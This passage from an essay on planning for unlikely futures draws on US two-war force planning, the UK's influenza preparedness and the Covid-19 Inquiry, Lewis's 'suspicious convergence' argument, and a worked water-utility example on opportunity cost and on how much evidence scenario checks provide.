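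During the Cold War, the large war to prepare for was one against the Soviet Union. In *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, Troxell (1997) traces how successive administrations prepared for everything else. Troxell, an army colonel who had worked as a force planner in the Pentagon, generally defends its standards. Under President Kennedy, the defence secretary Robert McNamara wanted enough conventional forces for "two and a half" wars: one in Europe against the Soviet Union, one in Asia against China, and a smaller contingency elsewhere. McNamara reasoned that forces able to handle the most threatening contingencies should be enough for the unexpected ones.

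But he did not rely on the reasoning alone. The Pentagon trained and equipped its forces for flexibility and gave a new Strike Command eight combat-ready divisions, with aircraft and airlift, for limited wars. In the 1980s the Reagan administration planned mainly for a global war with the Soviet Union, but it also kept developing a rapid deployment force for regions with few American bases. The Defense Department explained in its annual report for 1984 that "it would be too costly to try to tailor a unique force for each" region, so it meant to build capabilities that would be useful in more than one.

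Troxell also notes that the Cold War force was generally large and diverse enough to respond to many lesser contingencies. This makes the period weaker evidence for the lesser included case, the idea that preparing for a big war is by itself good preparation for a small one. A very large force will probably contain some units that suit a small conflict, and the Pentagon had paid separately for some of the force's flexibility.

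After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon sized its forces mainly for regional wars. William Perry, President Clinton's defence secretary, said in 1996 that the danger of regional conflict was now "neither lesser nor included", so planners had to account for it explicitly. The Pentagon's Bottom-Up Review of 1993 had already called for forces able to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. Its planners used two illustrative scenarios, starting about 45 days apart. For each war they counted on five army divisions, four or five aircraft carrier groups, one or two Marine expeditionary forces and up to 100 bombers, plus fighter wings and special forces.

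Planners had stopped treating regional wars as lesser cases of a global war, but they then made the same assumption about smaller operations, expecting a force built for two regional wars to handle peacekeeping, disaster relief and other small operations too. Troxell also applied this reasoning to larger threats, arguing that a force able to beat two regional opponents would provide the basis for a defence against a larger one, such as Russia or China.

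### Evidence from the Gulf War and from smaller conflicts

The best evidence for the lesser included case is the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States and its allies quickly defeated the Iraqi army with forces they had built to fight the Soviet bloc. As Stout remarks, the Iraqi army was a smaller and less competent version of the one they had prepared for. The war therefore supports the assumption for a smaller opponent of the same kind. It also influenced what planners considered afterwards, and Khalilzad and Ochmanek complained in *Strategic Appraisal 1997* (1997) that the Pentagon's narrow set of scenarios let it avoid addressing several serious emerging threats.

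Stout's main objection is that threats differ in kind as well as in scale. An army built to beat German or Soviet forces may be poorly prepared for insurgents or terrorists. He sees signs that the armed forces recognised this in the creation of the Army Special Forces in the 1960s, the 1990s debate about specialised peacekeeping units and the revival of counterinsurgency training in the 2000s.

Troxell writes that the operational commitments of American forces rose by 300% in the first years after the Cold War. The great majority were small operations, often under strict rules about the use of force. Critics argued that a force designed for regional wars could not carry out such missions efficiently. The Hart-Rudman Commission reviewed national security around the turn of the century. According to a chapter from National Defense University Press, the commission likewise found that the two-war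 standard was not producing the capabilities needed for such varied contingencies. It called for separate forces for stability operations and homeland security.

Troxell had answered this criticism in advance. He argued that a two-war force has the flexibility for a wide range of missions, while a force designed around peace operations could neither deter nor win a major war. The second point is strong, since failure in a major war would do far more harm. But it supports giving major wars priority and does not show that the same force will do well in small ones. Troxell also accepted that the United States could not conduct sizeable smaller operations while fighting two regional wars. Preparation for major wars therefore helped with smaller missions partly because each peacekeeping mission borrowed units that were also needed for the war plans. The Joint Staff developed a planning concept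 to track the missions that drew forces away.

Smaller conflicts can also require nearly as many ground combat brigades as a major war, even though they are less intense. The NDU Press chapter describes a proposal by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution for a force able to handle one major war and two prolonged smaller conflicts. He estimates that the major war would take at least 20 brigades and each smaller conflict at least 18, counting the units that must rotate through a long deployment.

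### How official planning changed

The assumption lasted into the 2000s. Army doctrine from 2001, which Stout quotes, held that forces able to dominate a land war could also "dominate any situation" in operations short of war. That same year, the Pentagon kept its two-war standard and added homeland defence and deterrence in four regions.

The occupation of Iraq forced a larger change. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2005 that senior officials had concluded that the standard made no allowance for such long missions. They drafted a new one that gave roughly equal attention to homeland defence, the campaign against terrorism and conventional war. The armed forces might still be large enough for two major wars, but the Pentagon would not necessarily configure them for more than one. The rest would prepare for a wider range of duties. The navy, for example, set up new units to operate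 on rivers. World Politics Review's *The New Rules* later said the military had stopped assuming that a force trained for big wars could automatically handle stability operations, disaster relief and counterinsurgency.

In its 2010 defence review, quoted by NDU Press, the Pentagon no longer accepted major regional wars as "the sole or even the primary template" for deciding the size and makeup of American forces. Planners instead tested the force against several combinations of scenarios. Major wars regained some importance in 2012, when guidance written under budget cuts required a force that could win one large campaign while denying a second aggressor its aims. By the end of the Obama administration, the NDU Press chapter discussed a return to a full two-war force as an option. It described this force as versatile "with the proper doctrine and training", a condition that the Army doctrine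 of 2001 had left out.

That condition fits the evidence fairly well. Transport aircraft, supply systems and disciplined troops are useful in almost any conflict, and the difficulties came mainly from doctrine, training and the length of the missions. The size of the carry-over is much harder to determine. The Gulf War and the occupation of Iraq involved the same country and many of the same kinds of forces, but they differed in aims and duration, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of preparation. We also don't know how a force built for counterinsurgency would have fared in Iraq. The case is good evidence that preparation carries over less when a conflict differs in kind, but planners cannot use it to estimate how much would carry over in another organisation.

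### Britain's influenza plan and its claim to be adaptable

British health officials made a similar claim about disease. Their plan, the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), followed an independent review of the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic and was still the only UK-wide pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

The department wrote that a new type of influenza was the most likely cause of a pandemic, but that its plans "could be adapted and deployed" in other situations, "such as an outbreak of another infectious disease". Its example was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that had caused an international outbreak in 2002 and 2003. The wording is narrower than later accounts suggest. The department referred to SARS "in health care settings" and acknowledged that such an outbreak would follow an "altogether different"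 pattern. Read closely, the passage is about adapting an influenza plan to an outbreak in hospitals and does not mention a coronavirus spreading through the whole population.

In another passage, the Department of Health said plans should be "flexible and adaptable for a wide range of scenarios" because influenza pandemics are unpredictable. That reason concerns only influenza, so this passage too is weak support for a claim about other diseases. The claim later became a slogan, "ready for flu, ready for anything".

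### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Her chapters on risk assessment and strategy show that the problem began with the government's scenarios. Its assessments contained only two for infectious disease, an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of some other new disease.

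| Assessment | Deaths, influenza pandemic | Deaths, other new disease | Other casualties, other new disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Both scenarios were meant to be "reasonable worst cases", severe but plausible. The smaller one was based entirely on the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak. The expert committee behind it had said a new disease was likely to emerge, but cautioned that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Hallett thought the health department had made a significant error by relying on SARS alone despite this caution. By the end of 2023, more than 230,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates, far more than in the smaller scenario and well below the number in the larger one, which was for influenza. Comparing the Covid-19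 deaths directly with the influenza figures is misleading, though, because those figures left out the effect of any countermeasures.

Officials thought the influenza scenario would be representative enough of all pandemics that they didn't need to prepare separately for another disease on that scale. Hallett found that they gave too little thought to the different skills and equipment such a disease might require. Contact tracing is the clearest example. In the smaller scenario, officials assumed that basic tracing would control the outbreak, and in the influenza strategy they largely gave up on containing the virus. Nobody planned for a disease that was too widespread for the existing tracing teams but might have been slowed by a much larger system. The health service's programme for dangerous infections already used testing, tracing and isolation routinely, and Hallett thought planners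 could have scaled these up if they had considered the two kinds of outbreak together.

In its risk assessments between 2008 and 2019, the government also repeatedly claimed to have a back-up, a national contingency plan for SARS held by the health department. The Inquiry asked for this plan but received only an interim plan that a health agency had written in 2003 and an internal document from 2014 on a related disease. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed, so there was probably no national SARS plan that could have helped with a different outbreak.

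Hallett's criticism of the strategy's doctrine goes further. The strategy said it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either abroad or on arrival in Britain. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment, which means up to 837,500 deaths in a population of about 67 million. It aimed to cope with as many as 315,000 additional deaths in the first fifteen weeks and contained no plan for suppressing the virus. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy for more than a year when the pandemic began, so he had some reason to blame the doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor agreed that the assumption was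 a failure, and Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. Whitty thought too little planning had gone into stopping a pandemic, but that it was sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed.

The pandemic also put pressure on many services through a single cause. Hallett describes how a disease leads a government to restrict normal life, the restrictions damage the economy and require heavy borrowing, and the debt can later reduce government spending on health. The risk assessments had treated emergencies mostly one at a time. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to warn the official in charge of the assessments that they did not capture such connections well enough. Health and social care were already running close to or beyond capacity, so they had few spare resources to redeploy.

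George Osborne, a former chancellor, argued that sound public finances were one resource that did carry over, because they had allowed the government to borrow and spend very large sums in the crisis. He was defending his own record, but the general point is reasonable. The Inquiry put the expected cost of government spending on Covid-19 at more than £376 billion. Such spending can support people who cannot work, but it cannot make up for months of missed preparation once an outbreak has begun.

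### Was influenza the wrong disease or was the plan a poor one?

When the pandemic came, the government largely abandoned the 2011 strategy rather than adapting it, and improvised a lockdown. Hallett treats this as evidence that the strategy was not adaptable enough, but she also writes that it was "never in fact properly tested". Both statements can be true, but without a proper test, the decision to abandon the strategy shows only that officials judged it unsuitable, not how it would have worked.

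Scientists who responded to the report also disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, the statistician Thomas House said the popular summary "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense to him. He pointed out that health authorities do not respond to all coronaviruses alike, since the coronavirus diseases SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) call for different measures. He added that British planners had never meant to treat every influenza pandemic as mild.

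House also observed that large-scale restrictions were not a new idea in 2020. American officials proposed something similar under President George W. Bush and shelved it under President Obama, and other countries to some extent followed. Experts seriously doubted whether such measures would reduce transmission at all, and worried about their effect on people's wellbeing. On this account, British planners left lockdowns out partly because they had weighed the harms and benefits, and their judgement would have applied to influenza as well. House had sat on the government's modelling subcommittee and was partly defending the consensus of its advisers. His point about the virus families is a good one regardless. "Influenza" and "coronavirus" are labels for groups of diseases, and planners need to know how quickly a disease spreads, how severe it is and whether people pass it on before they feel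 ill.

Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at Oxford, was harsher, calling the plan unfit for purpose, "as much for flu as for other viruses", because its authors had not considered holding back the pandemic while scientists prepared vaccines. Jimmy Whitworth of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine added that Britain had only partly carried out even its influenza preparations. If they are right, the British case is weaker evidence about carry-over than it seems, because a plan that would have done badly even in an influenza pandemic had little benefit to carry over to any other future.

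Other experts gave more weight to the differences between the diseases. Martin Hibberd, a colleague of Whitworth's, thought much of the influenza planning would apply to other infections, but not all of it. A highly contagious influenza, which people can spread with few symptoms, would be very hard to control. Countries had stopped SARS in 2003 because most patients showed symptoms before they could infect anyone. Covid-19 fitted neither pattern exactly, and Hibberd judged that countries which tried to prevent transmission, as they had with SARS, did better. Tom Solomon of the University of Liverpool also thought that testing people without symptoms and isolating their contacts mattered much more for Covid-19 than it would for influenza. On this view, the strategy's doctrine may have been defensible for influenza but may then have misdirected the response to Covid-19.

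The evidence does not show how much of the trouble came from preparing for the wrong disease and how much from a poor plan. Britain did not face a severe influenza pandemic between 2011 and 2020, so nobody knows how well the strategy would have worked against one. Nobody knows how Britain would have coped with Covid-19 without its influenza preparations either, and some of them may have helped. But officials said for nearly a decade that they could adapt their plans, and the Inquiry found little sign that they had worked out how. Planners who count on adapting their preparations to a different future should be able to say who would make the changes, with what equipment and how quickly.

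### From plans to capabilities

Since the pandemic, British officials have moved towards preparing capabilities needed for several diseases. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now thought more about which flexible capabilities it could combine to suit a particular disease. Vallance agreed that the government could not have a specific response ready for every eventuality. A civil servant who had run the risk assessments said the practical reason was that her office lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios.

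This approach still assumes that preparing for one disease helps with another, but it relies on shared functions such as testing and tracing instead of a detailed plan for one disease. Planners also need several scenarios, because they cannot tell which capabilities are general until they have checked them against different diseases. Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of possibilities, with attention to prevention and to the effects of the response itself, but she did not ask for a plan for every pathogen.

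By the time Hallett reported in July 2024, the government had done part of this. In 2021 it replaced a board devoted to influenza with one that covered a broad range of pandemics. Its 2022 risk assessment contained more general pandemic scenarios, and in 2023 it updated its strategy for biological threats. It had also published a framework for resilience to emergencies in general. Hallett welcomed the improved scenarios but said the framework lacked detail and urgency, with some deadlines as late as 2030 and no new money. The 2022 risk assessment did not appear to deal with connections between risks, and the 2011 influenza strategy remained unchanged.

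## Why a useful plan need not be the best one

The water board saw the reservoir's yield of 40 in a long drought as a point in its favour. That is 40 more than the town would get if the utility did nothing, but doing nothing was not one of the board's options. For the same money, the mixed programme would yield 70 in a drought and desalination would yield 100. Economists call the benefit of the best alternative use of resources the *opportunity cost* of a choice. Premise 2 is a claim about opportunity cost because it compares the plan's benefits with those of its rivals, so a comparison with doing nothing cannot establish it.

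### The same futures, counted for and against

Changing the comparison can turn a future that seems to support a plan into one that counts against it.

| Scenario | Probability | Reservoir minus doing nothing | Reservoir minus mixed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 80% | 100 | 10 |
| Long drought | 15% | 40 | -30 |
| Collapse of demand | 5% | 20 | -40 |
| Expected value | | 87 | 1.5 |

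The drought and the collapse together add 7 points to the reservoir's expected value compared with doing nothing. Steady growth puts the reservoir 8 points ahead of the mixed programme, but the two unlikely futures reduce that lead by 6.5 points. On its own probabilities, the board is still right to prefer the reservoir, even though these two futures together favour the mixed programme.

The utility also can't base its choice on a single scenario. Desalination would gain 100 in a drought but lose 40 if demand collapses, so the reservoir's 60-point disadvantage in a drought is not a reason to switch until somebody has weighed it against the rest of the table.

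A plan should sometimes be compared with doing nothing. If a government grant pays only for dams, the utility gives up no other project by building one. The same is true of money already spent. Once the dam is standing, the utility can run, sell or alter it, but it can no longer spend that money on a pipeline. Most existing plans are part finished, so the opportunity cost applies only to the money the organisation can still redirect. This gives an existing plan an advantage, since finishing a half-built reservoir costs less than starting something else. But that advantage comes from the work already done and would exist even if nobody had considered an unlikely future.

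### Lewis on suspicious convergence

A board could avoid the comparison if its plan, which is the best one for the most probable outlook, were also the best one for a drought. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis, a doctor, explains why that would be surprising. He wrote the essay for effective altruists, who try to put their money and time where they will do the most good.

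Lewis imagines a conversation in which Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is best for that too. Eleanor has good reason to be suspicious, because the best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another.

To explain why, Lewis pictures each option as a point on a chart, with its score by one standard along the bottom and by a second standard up the side. He distinguishes three patterns. With *no convergence*, the points form a shapeless cloud, and you can't predict an option's second score from its first. With *strong convergence*, they lie on a straight line, and the option that is best by one standard is always best by the other. Most real cases show *weak convergence*, where the points form a tilted oval. For instance, people who run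 fast tend to throw far, because both depend partly on general fitness.

Under weak convergence, learning that an option is best by the first standard should raise our opinion of how it does by the second. It is still unlikely to be best by both, for two reasons. One reason is that the standards trade off against each other at the top. Fitness helps with both running and throwing, but elite runners and throwers each train at the expense of the other skill. The other reason is that the second score also depends on other factors, and many options are nearly as good as the winner by the first standard, so one of them will probably be luckier in those factors. Very fast servers tend to be good tennis players, but the fastest server in the world is not the best player.

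The same argument applies to a plan judged in two scenarios, with its payoff in each as the two scores. The water utility example illustrates both effects, though three plans with invented payoffs can't establish them. Payoffs under steady growth and drought have a correlation of about -0.94, an extreme trade-off in which the plans that do best in one scenario do worst in the other. Payoffs under steady growth and a collapse of demand have a correlation of about 0.83, mostly because desalination does badly in both. Yet the best plan is the reservoir under steady growth and the mixed programme when demand collapses.

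Trade-offs become even more common once planners discard dominated plans. If there are no ties, a plan that is best in both of two scenarios dominates every rival. So if several plans remain, none is best in both scenarios, and their rankings in the two scenarios are exactly opposite. The utility's plans fit this pattern for growth and drought. The reservoir ranks first, the mixed programme second and desalination third in one, and the order is reversed in the other. A board that still has several plans to choose from after this step can therefore rule out the convergence it was hoping for, in which the same plan is best in both futures.

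### The chance that one plan wins twice

We can put a number on the surprise in a simple case. Suppose there are two plans, and chance determines their payoffs in two scenarios. The payoffs follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the two plans are independent of each other, and *r* is the correlation between a plan's payoff in one scenario and its payoff in the other. The chance that the same plan wins in both scenarios is

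1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The first plan's lead over the second can be positive or negative, and its leads in the two scenarios also have correlation *r*. We can picture these leads as two directions separated by the angle whose cosine is *r*. The probability that the leads have opposite signs is that angle divided by 180 degrees. If *r* is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, so a different plan wins in each scenario a third of the time, and the same plan wins both two thirds of the time. The probability that the same plan wins both is one half if *r* is 0 and about 86% if *r* is 0.9. If there is a trade-off between the scenarios, *r* is negative and this probability falls below one half, to a third when *r* is -0.5.

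There is no such simple formula for more than two plans, but the writer Gwern simulated the problem for *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The table shows some of the results alongside the chances for unrelated payoffs.

| Number of plans | Chance that one plan wins twice, *r* = 0 | Chance that one plan wins twice, *r* = 0.25 | Correlation needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 0 |
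| 3 | 33% | 43% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 0.85 |

With 100 plans, the two measures must have a correlation of about 0.91 to give an even chance that the same plan ranks first on both. With a million plans, that outcome is close to impossible even at a correlation of 0.95, which Gwern compares to the correlation between the same people's scores on two sittings of the American college entrance test.

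For any correlation below 1, the chance that the same plan is best in both scenarios tends to zero as the number of plans grows. In *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015) studied how likely several weather stations are to record their highest rainfall on the same day. Days correspond to plans here, and stations to scenarios. They proved that, under mild conditions, this chance converges to a limit as the number of days increases. For two stations, the limit is zero exactly when the two maximum readings become independent in the long run. Sibuya (1960), whom Gwern cites, showed that the maxima of normal variables become independent whenever the correlation is below 1, so the limit is zero in that case.

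Gwern makes a stronger claim about the limit, that the chance of a double win approaches one divided by the number of plans, which is the chance when payoffs are unrelated. The simulations don't support this. At a correlation of 0.25, the chance is 1.16 times that figure with two plans and 2.2 times with twenty. As the number of plans grows, the chance of a double win therefore falls, but by a smaller proportion than it would if payoffs were unrelated.

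The formula treats plans as random draws from a bell curve, which real plans are not, and a utility can examine its payoffs directly. The formula is therefore most useful as a benchmark for a claim that nobody has checked. For example, a board with ten candidate plans might say that its favourite for steady growth is also the best for a drought. If the two futures have only a little in common, the chance that the board is right, before anyone checks, is roughly one in five.

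### When a double win is less surprising

Lewis lists three circumstances that make one option more likely to rank first by both standards: few options, a strong correlation between the standards, and heavy tails, meaning that a few options score far above the rest.

His example of a short list is a choice between giving to the opera and punching people in the face, where the opera wins by almost any standard. Comparing the existing plan with doing nothing is much the same, since the plan has only one weak rival. The utility's list of three is also short, but only because the board left out most of the many ways to supply a town with water. Leaving them out makes it easier for the reservoir to win in every scenario without improving the reservoir.

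A strong correlation between how plans perform in two scenarios is a better reason to expect the same plan to be best in both. The best plan for an eighteen-month drought, for example, is probably also the best for a two-year one. But two scenarios in which plans rank so similarly are close to being one scenario, so doing best in both is little evidence of how a plan would do in a very different future.

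The third exception needs a qualification. Dombry and colleagues point out that the chance of a double win depends only on how the scores are linked, and that stretching the scale of either score doesn't change it. Suppose we replace each payoff with a number that doubles for every extra point. The new scores have much heavier tails, and the leading plan is far ahead of the others, but the order of the plans stays the same, so the same plans win. Heavy tails make a double win more likely only if the same cause produces the extreme scores in both scenarios. For example, if the town's water were about to become undrinkable, a new treatment works might score far above every other project whether demand grew, demand collapsed or a drought came.

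In such cases the chance need not fall to zero. In the logistic model, a standard way of representing linked extremes, it tends to 1 - α for two scenarios, where α runs from nearly 0 (the extremes always coincide) to 1 (they are independent). With α at 0.5, the chance that a single plan is best in both scenarios tends to 50% as the list of plans grows. For three scenarios it tends to 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Dombry, Falk and Zott (2015), in *On functional records and champions*, call an observation that is highest on every measure a "champion". Their extension of the result shows that if the maxima on even one pair of measures are independent in the limit, the chance of a champion tends to zero, however closely the other measures are linked. A board with a long list of plans therefore has little chance of finding one that is best in a dozen scenarios unless the extremes are linked in every pair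 of them.

### "Good in both" is a different claim

Lewis accepts that an option which is best by one standard will often be good by another, but he is sceptical of claims that it is best by both. He says it would be surprising if a vegan diet were the best for animal welfare, the environment, health and taste all at once. It is much less suspicious to say that the diet is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse on taste.

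In the normal model, a useful plan can fall well short of the best one. According to Gwern's figures, the best of ten options scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures the typical spread of the scores.) If the correlation between two scenarios is 0.5, the winner in one scores on average half of that in the other, or 0.77 standard deviations above the mean. This is better than about 78% of plans, but 0.77 standard deviations below the average score of the best plan for the second scenario. In general, the expected shortfall is the winner's margin over the average multiplied by 1 - *r*, where *r* is the correlation.

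So planners who find that their plan does well in an unlikely future are usually right. With even a modest correlation, they would have found the same for most plans that were strong in the probable outlook. The finding supports premise 1, but premise 2 depends on the size of the shortfall.

By the same arithmetic, a plan can fail to come first and still be close to the best. Gwern objects to judging candidates by whether they win on every count, because the best all-round candidate will rarely be top on any one of them. If plans' results in two scenarios have a correlation of 0.78, the best of ten plans in one scenario has only an even chance of being best in the other, but on average it falls just 0.34 standard deviations short of the best plan there. A board therefore should not reject the reservoir merely because desalination does better in a drought.

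Another reply is that a broadly defined option can contain the best plan for each of several futures even if no single plan is best in all of them. "Improving the pipe network" might include leak repair, the best choice for one future, and a link to a neighbouring town, the best for another. The category is then best in both futures, and there is nothing suspicious about that. But the utility still has to choose between the two plans when it decides which pipes to spend its money on.

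### Biased and right

Eleanor may suspect that Oliver simply likes opera. If so, she should rely less on his presentation of the evidence, because a committed advocate tends to leave out considerations on the other side. But Lewis warns her that a biased person can still be right, and Oliver's arguments may be sound whatever his motives.

Lewis finds the same pattern among effective altruists. Some who had long supported charities for the global poor became convinced that the far future matters far more than the present, and then argued that those same charities were also the best way to improve the far future. He says they usually point to some benefits that poverty relief has for the future and observe that any direct attempt to help the future is highly speculative. They don't show that the indirect benefits of poverty relief are less speculative, or that poverty relief brings more of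 them than other indirect approaches would. A planner leaves out the same comparison by reporting only that the reservoir helps in a drought and that droughts are hard to plan for.

Lewis suggests some ways to tell bias from real knowledge. If people who encountered the opera before they thought about human welfare support it far more often than people who thought about welfare first, prior attachment is probably affecting somebody's judgement. A planning office could run a similar test by giving the drought scenario to engineers who have never worked on the reservoir and asking what they would build.

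The explanation may also be innocent. In a comment on the essay, the head of Giving What We Can, an organisation concerned with global poverty, said that people expected her to defend poverty relief as the best cause because of her job, although she was deeply uncertain whether it was. Similarly, the engineer may be presenting the case for the reservoir because the board asked for it. That is a fair defence of the engineer, but the board has still heard the best case for only one of its plans.

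### Climate and air pollution as a test

Critics have complained that Lewis's argument is speculative and that real causes often converge. In an online discussion, one critic pointed out that one of the best charities for fighting climate change also seems to be among the best for reducing air pollution. This looks like a strong counterexample, because burning less fossil fuel helps with both.

Another participant replied that the two aims still favour different measures. Taking sulphur out of diesel greatly improves air quality but does very little for the climate. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution by a factor of about fifteen but greenhouse gas emissions by a factor of only two. The same is true of meat substitutes, another of the critic's examples. Someone mainly concerned about animal suffering would probably start by replacing chicken, while someone mainly concerned about the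 climate would start with beef. These figures are rough estimates from an informal exchange, but Lewis would predict this pattern, in which the benefits are correlated but the best choices differ.

The critic then agreed that the best measure for one aim is unlikely to be the best for another, and defended a narrower claim. If there is strong evidence that a measure works well for two aims, we should expect it to do well for a related third aim, especially when every measure directed at the third aim is highly speculative. Lewis allows for something close to this, noting that some things are so hard to estimate directly that an indirect indicator does better. We should use whichever of the two is more closely correlated with the truth.

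This is the best available defence of an existing plan, but its strength depends on the future in question. Engineers can estimate fairly well how a reservoir or a desalination plant would perform in a drought, so the board need not infer this from how the plans perform in ordinary years. For a future that nobody can model, a plan's record across several known futures may be the best evidence. But rival plans have such records too, and the mixed programme performs more steadily across the known futures than the reservoir does.

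The participants also touched on whether to treat the two aims separately. A death from air pollution matters as much as a death from climate change, so a donor could try to prevent as many deaths as possible from the two causes combined. The measure that does this might not be the best one for either cause. Similarly, the plan with the highest expected value across all scenarios might not be the best plan for any one of them.

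Another commenter on Lewis's essay prefers separate policies for poverty and climate. The Tinbergen rule in economics holds that a government needs at least as many policy instruments as it has targets. On this view, rich countries should spend aid on whatever reduces poverty most, even if that sometimes means gas power, and use separate money to protect the climate, for example by paying to preserve the Brazilian rainforest at about $13 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. But each case needs checking, because a measure that serves two purposes can still be very good at one of them. By the commenter's own figures, paying Ugandan farmers to conserve their forests, which serves both aims, avoided emissions at $0.46 per ton. A small trial and a national programme are not a fair comparison, though, and the low price may not last if the scheme grows.

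### Moving one unit of money

The board can keep most of the reservoir plan and change part of it, rather than keep or abandon all of it. A plan can be the right choice overall even if its last unit of spending would be better used elsewhere.

Suppose the utility takes one unit of money from the top of the dam and uses it to reopen a disused well. Outside a drought the town rarely needs either, and the lower dam costs it 2 points. In a drought the well is worth 15 points more than the lost height. With a 15% chance of drought, the expected gain from the move is

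0.15 × 15 - 0.85 × 2 = 2.25 - 1.70 = 0.55.

The reservoir's expected value rises from 87 to 87.55. The board was right to rank the reservoir above the alternatives, but it would have missed this improvement if it had asked only whether the reservoir helps in a drought.

The move is worthwhile because the top of the dam is the least valuable part of the reservoir, while the well is the cheapest new source of water in a drought. Comparing whole plans obscures this because the totals include the valuable parts of the dam along with the marginal ones. The gains are also limited. If moving a second unit would lose 3 points outside a drought and gain only 8 in one, the expected result would be 1.20 - 2.55, a loss of 1.35, and the board should stop after the first. Some spending can't be moved in small amounts. Engineers can lower a dam slightly, but a small fraction of a desalination plant produces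 no water.

Lewis makes a related point about animal charities. If their main value lay in their effects on the far future, their supporters ought to favour the projects with the largest such effects, and these would probably differ from the projects that help animals most today. He finds it suspicious that the recommended projects are usually the same. Planners can apply this check to their own plans. If a board says it is now building the reservoir partly because of how it would perform in a drought, some detail of the design, such as the height of the dam or the provision for a well, should probably have changed.

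The revised plan has payoffs of 98 under steady growth, 55 in a long drought and 18 if demand collapses. It has the highest expected value of the four plans now on the list, but it is not the best in any of the three scenarios.

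## How much a favourable scenario check proves

The reservoir plan would do some good in a long drought and in a collapse of demand, with or without the lower dam and reopened well. So would the badly sited reservoir with payoffs of 95, 35 and 20, even though the original dominates it. A check that all three plans pass can't help the board choose between them. Premise 3 of the argument from unlikely futures, that the check could have come out otherwise, holds here in a narrow sense, because desalination would fail the check. But the board also needs to know how often a poor plan would pass.

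### What a pass is worth

A result supports a claim only to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose the board thinks its plan is equally likely to be robust or fragile, where "fragile" means not robust by the board's chosen measure. The table compares two hypothetical checks.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of robust plans that pass | 95% | 80% |
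| Share of fragile plans that pass | 80% | 20% |
| Confidence that the plan is robust after a pass | 54% | 80% |
| Confidence that the plan is robust after a failure | 20% | 20% |

The last two rows come from applying each check to an imagined 100 robust plans and 100 fragile ones. The lenient check passes 95 of the robust plans and 80 of the fragile ones, so 95 of the 175 that pass are robust, or 54%. The strict check passes 80 robust plans and 20 fragile ones, so 80% of those that pass are robust. Although the strict check wrongly fails a fifth of the robust plans, passing it is much better evidence that a plan is robust. With the lenient check, the board learns much only from a failure.

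Each pass multiplies the odds that the plan is robust by the ratio of the two pass rates. This ratio is about 1.19 for the lenient check and 4 for the strict one, so a plan would have to pass about eight lenient checks to raise the odds as much as one strict pass does. Even that assumes the eight results are independent, and results from eight similar droughts would not be.

Nobody knows these pass rates for a real check, but planners can estimate them roughly by running the check on plans that nobody wants. The water board could test the badly sited reservoir alongside its three original candidates. If a robust plan is one with a payoff of at least 50 in every scenario, only the mixed programme qualifies. When each plan is compared with doing nothing, desalination fails and the other three pass. Knowing only that a plan had passed would therefore raise the chance that it was the robust one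 from one in four to one in three.

### Choosing the scenarios

A plan's chance of passing a scenario check depends heavily on who picks the scenarios. Suppose ten futures matter equally, and a plan does well in seven of them. If the board draws three at random, the plan has a 29% chance of doing well in all three (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8). If the plan's owners choose three futures to suit it, it always passes, but so would a plan that does well in only three of the ten.

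| Futures, out of ten, in which the plan does well | Passes three drawn at random | Passes three chosen to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 8% | 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 100% |

If the plan passes in three futures picked at random, that is strong evidence that it does well in nine futures rather than five, but if the three were chosen deliberately, the pass doesn't help tell those two possibilities apart.

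Milder selection also makes the check much weaker evidence. Suppose the planners draw five of the ten futures at random, then drop the two least favourable to the plan. A plan that does well in seven of the ten passes 92% of the time, and one that does well in only five passes half the time.

Planners can do this without meaning to mislead anyone. Ram (2012), in *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, explains that scenario planners leave out what they believe could not happen, and that this judgement is partly subjective. If they built their plan around what they expect, the futures they leave out are likely to include many in which the plan does badly.

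A long list of scenarios gives little protection if the scenarios are similar. *A history of futures*, a review of sixty years of Dutch water planning, found that studies came to use more scenarios but mostly extrapolated existing trends. None of the scenarios contained a surprise, and planners often still designed their strategy for just one.

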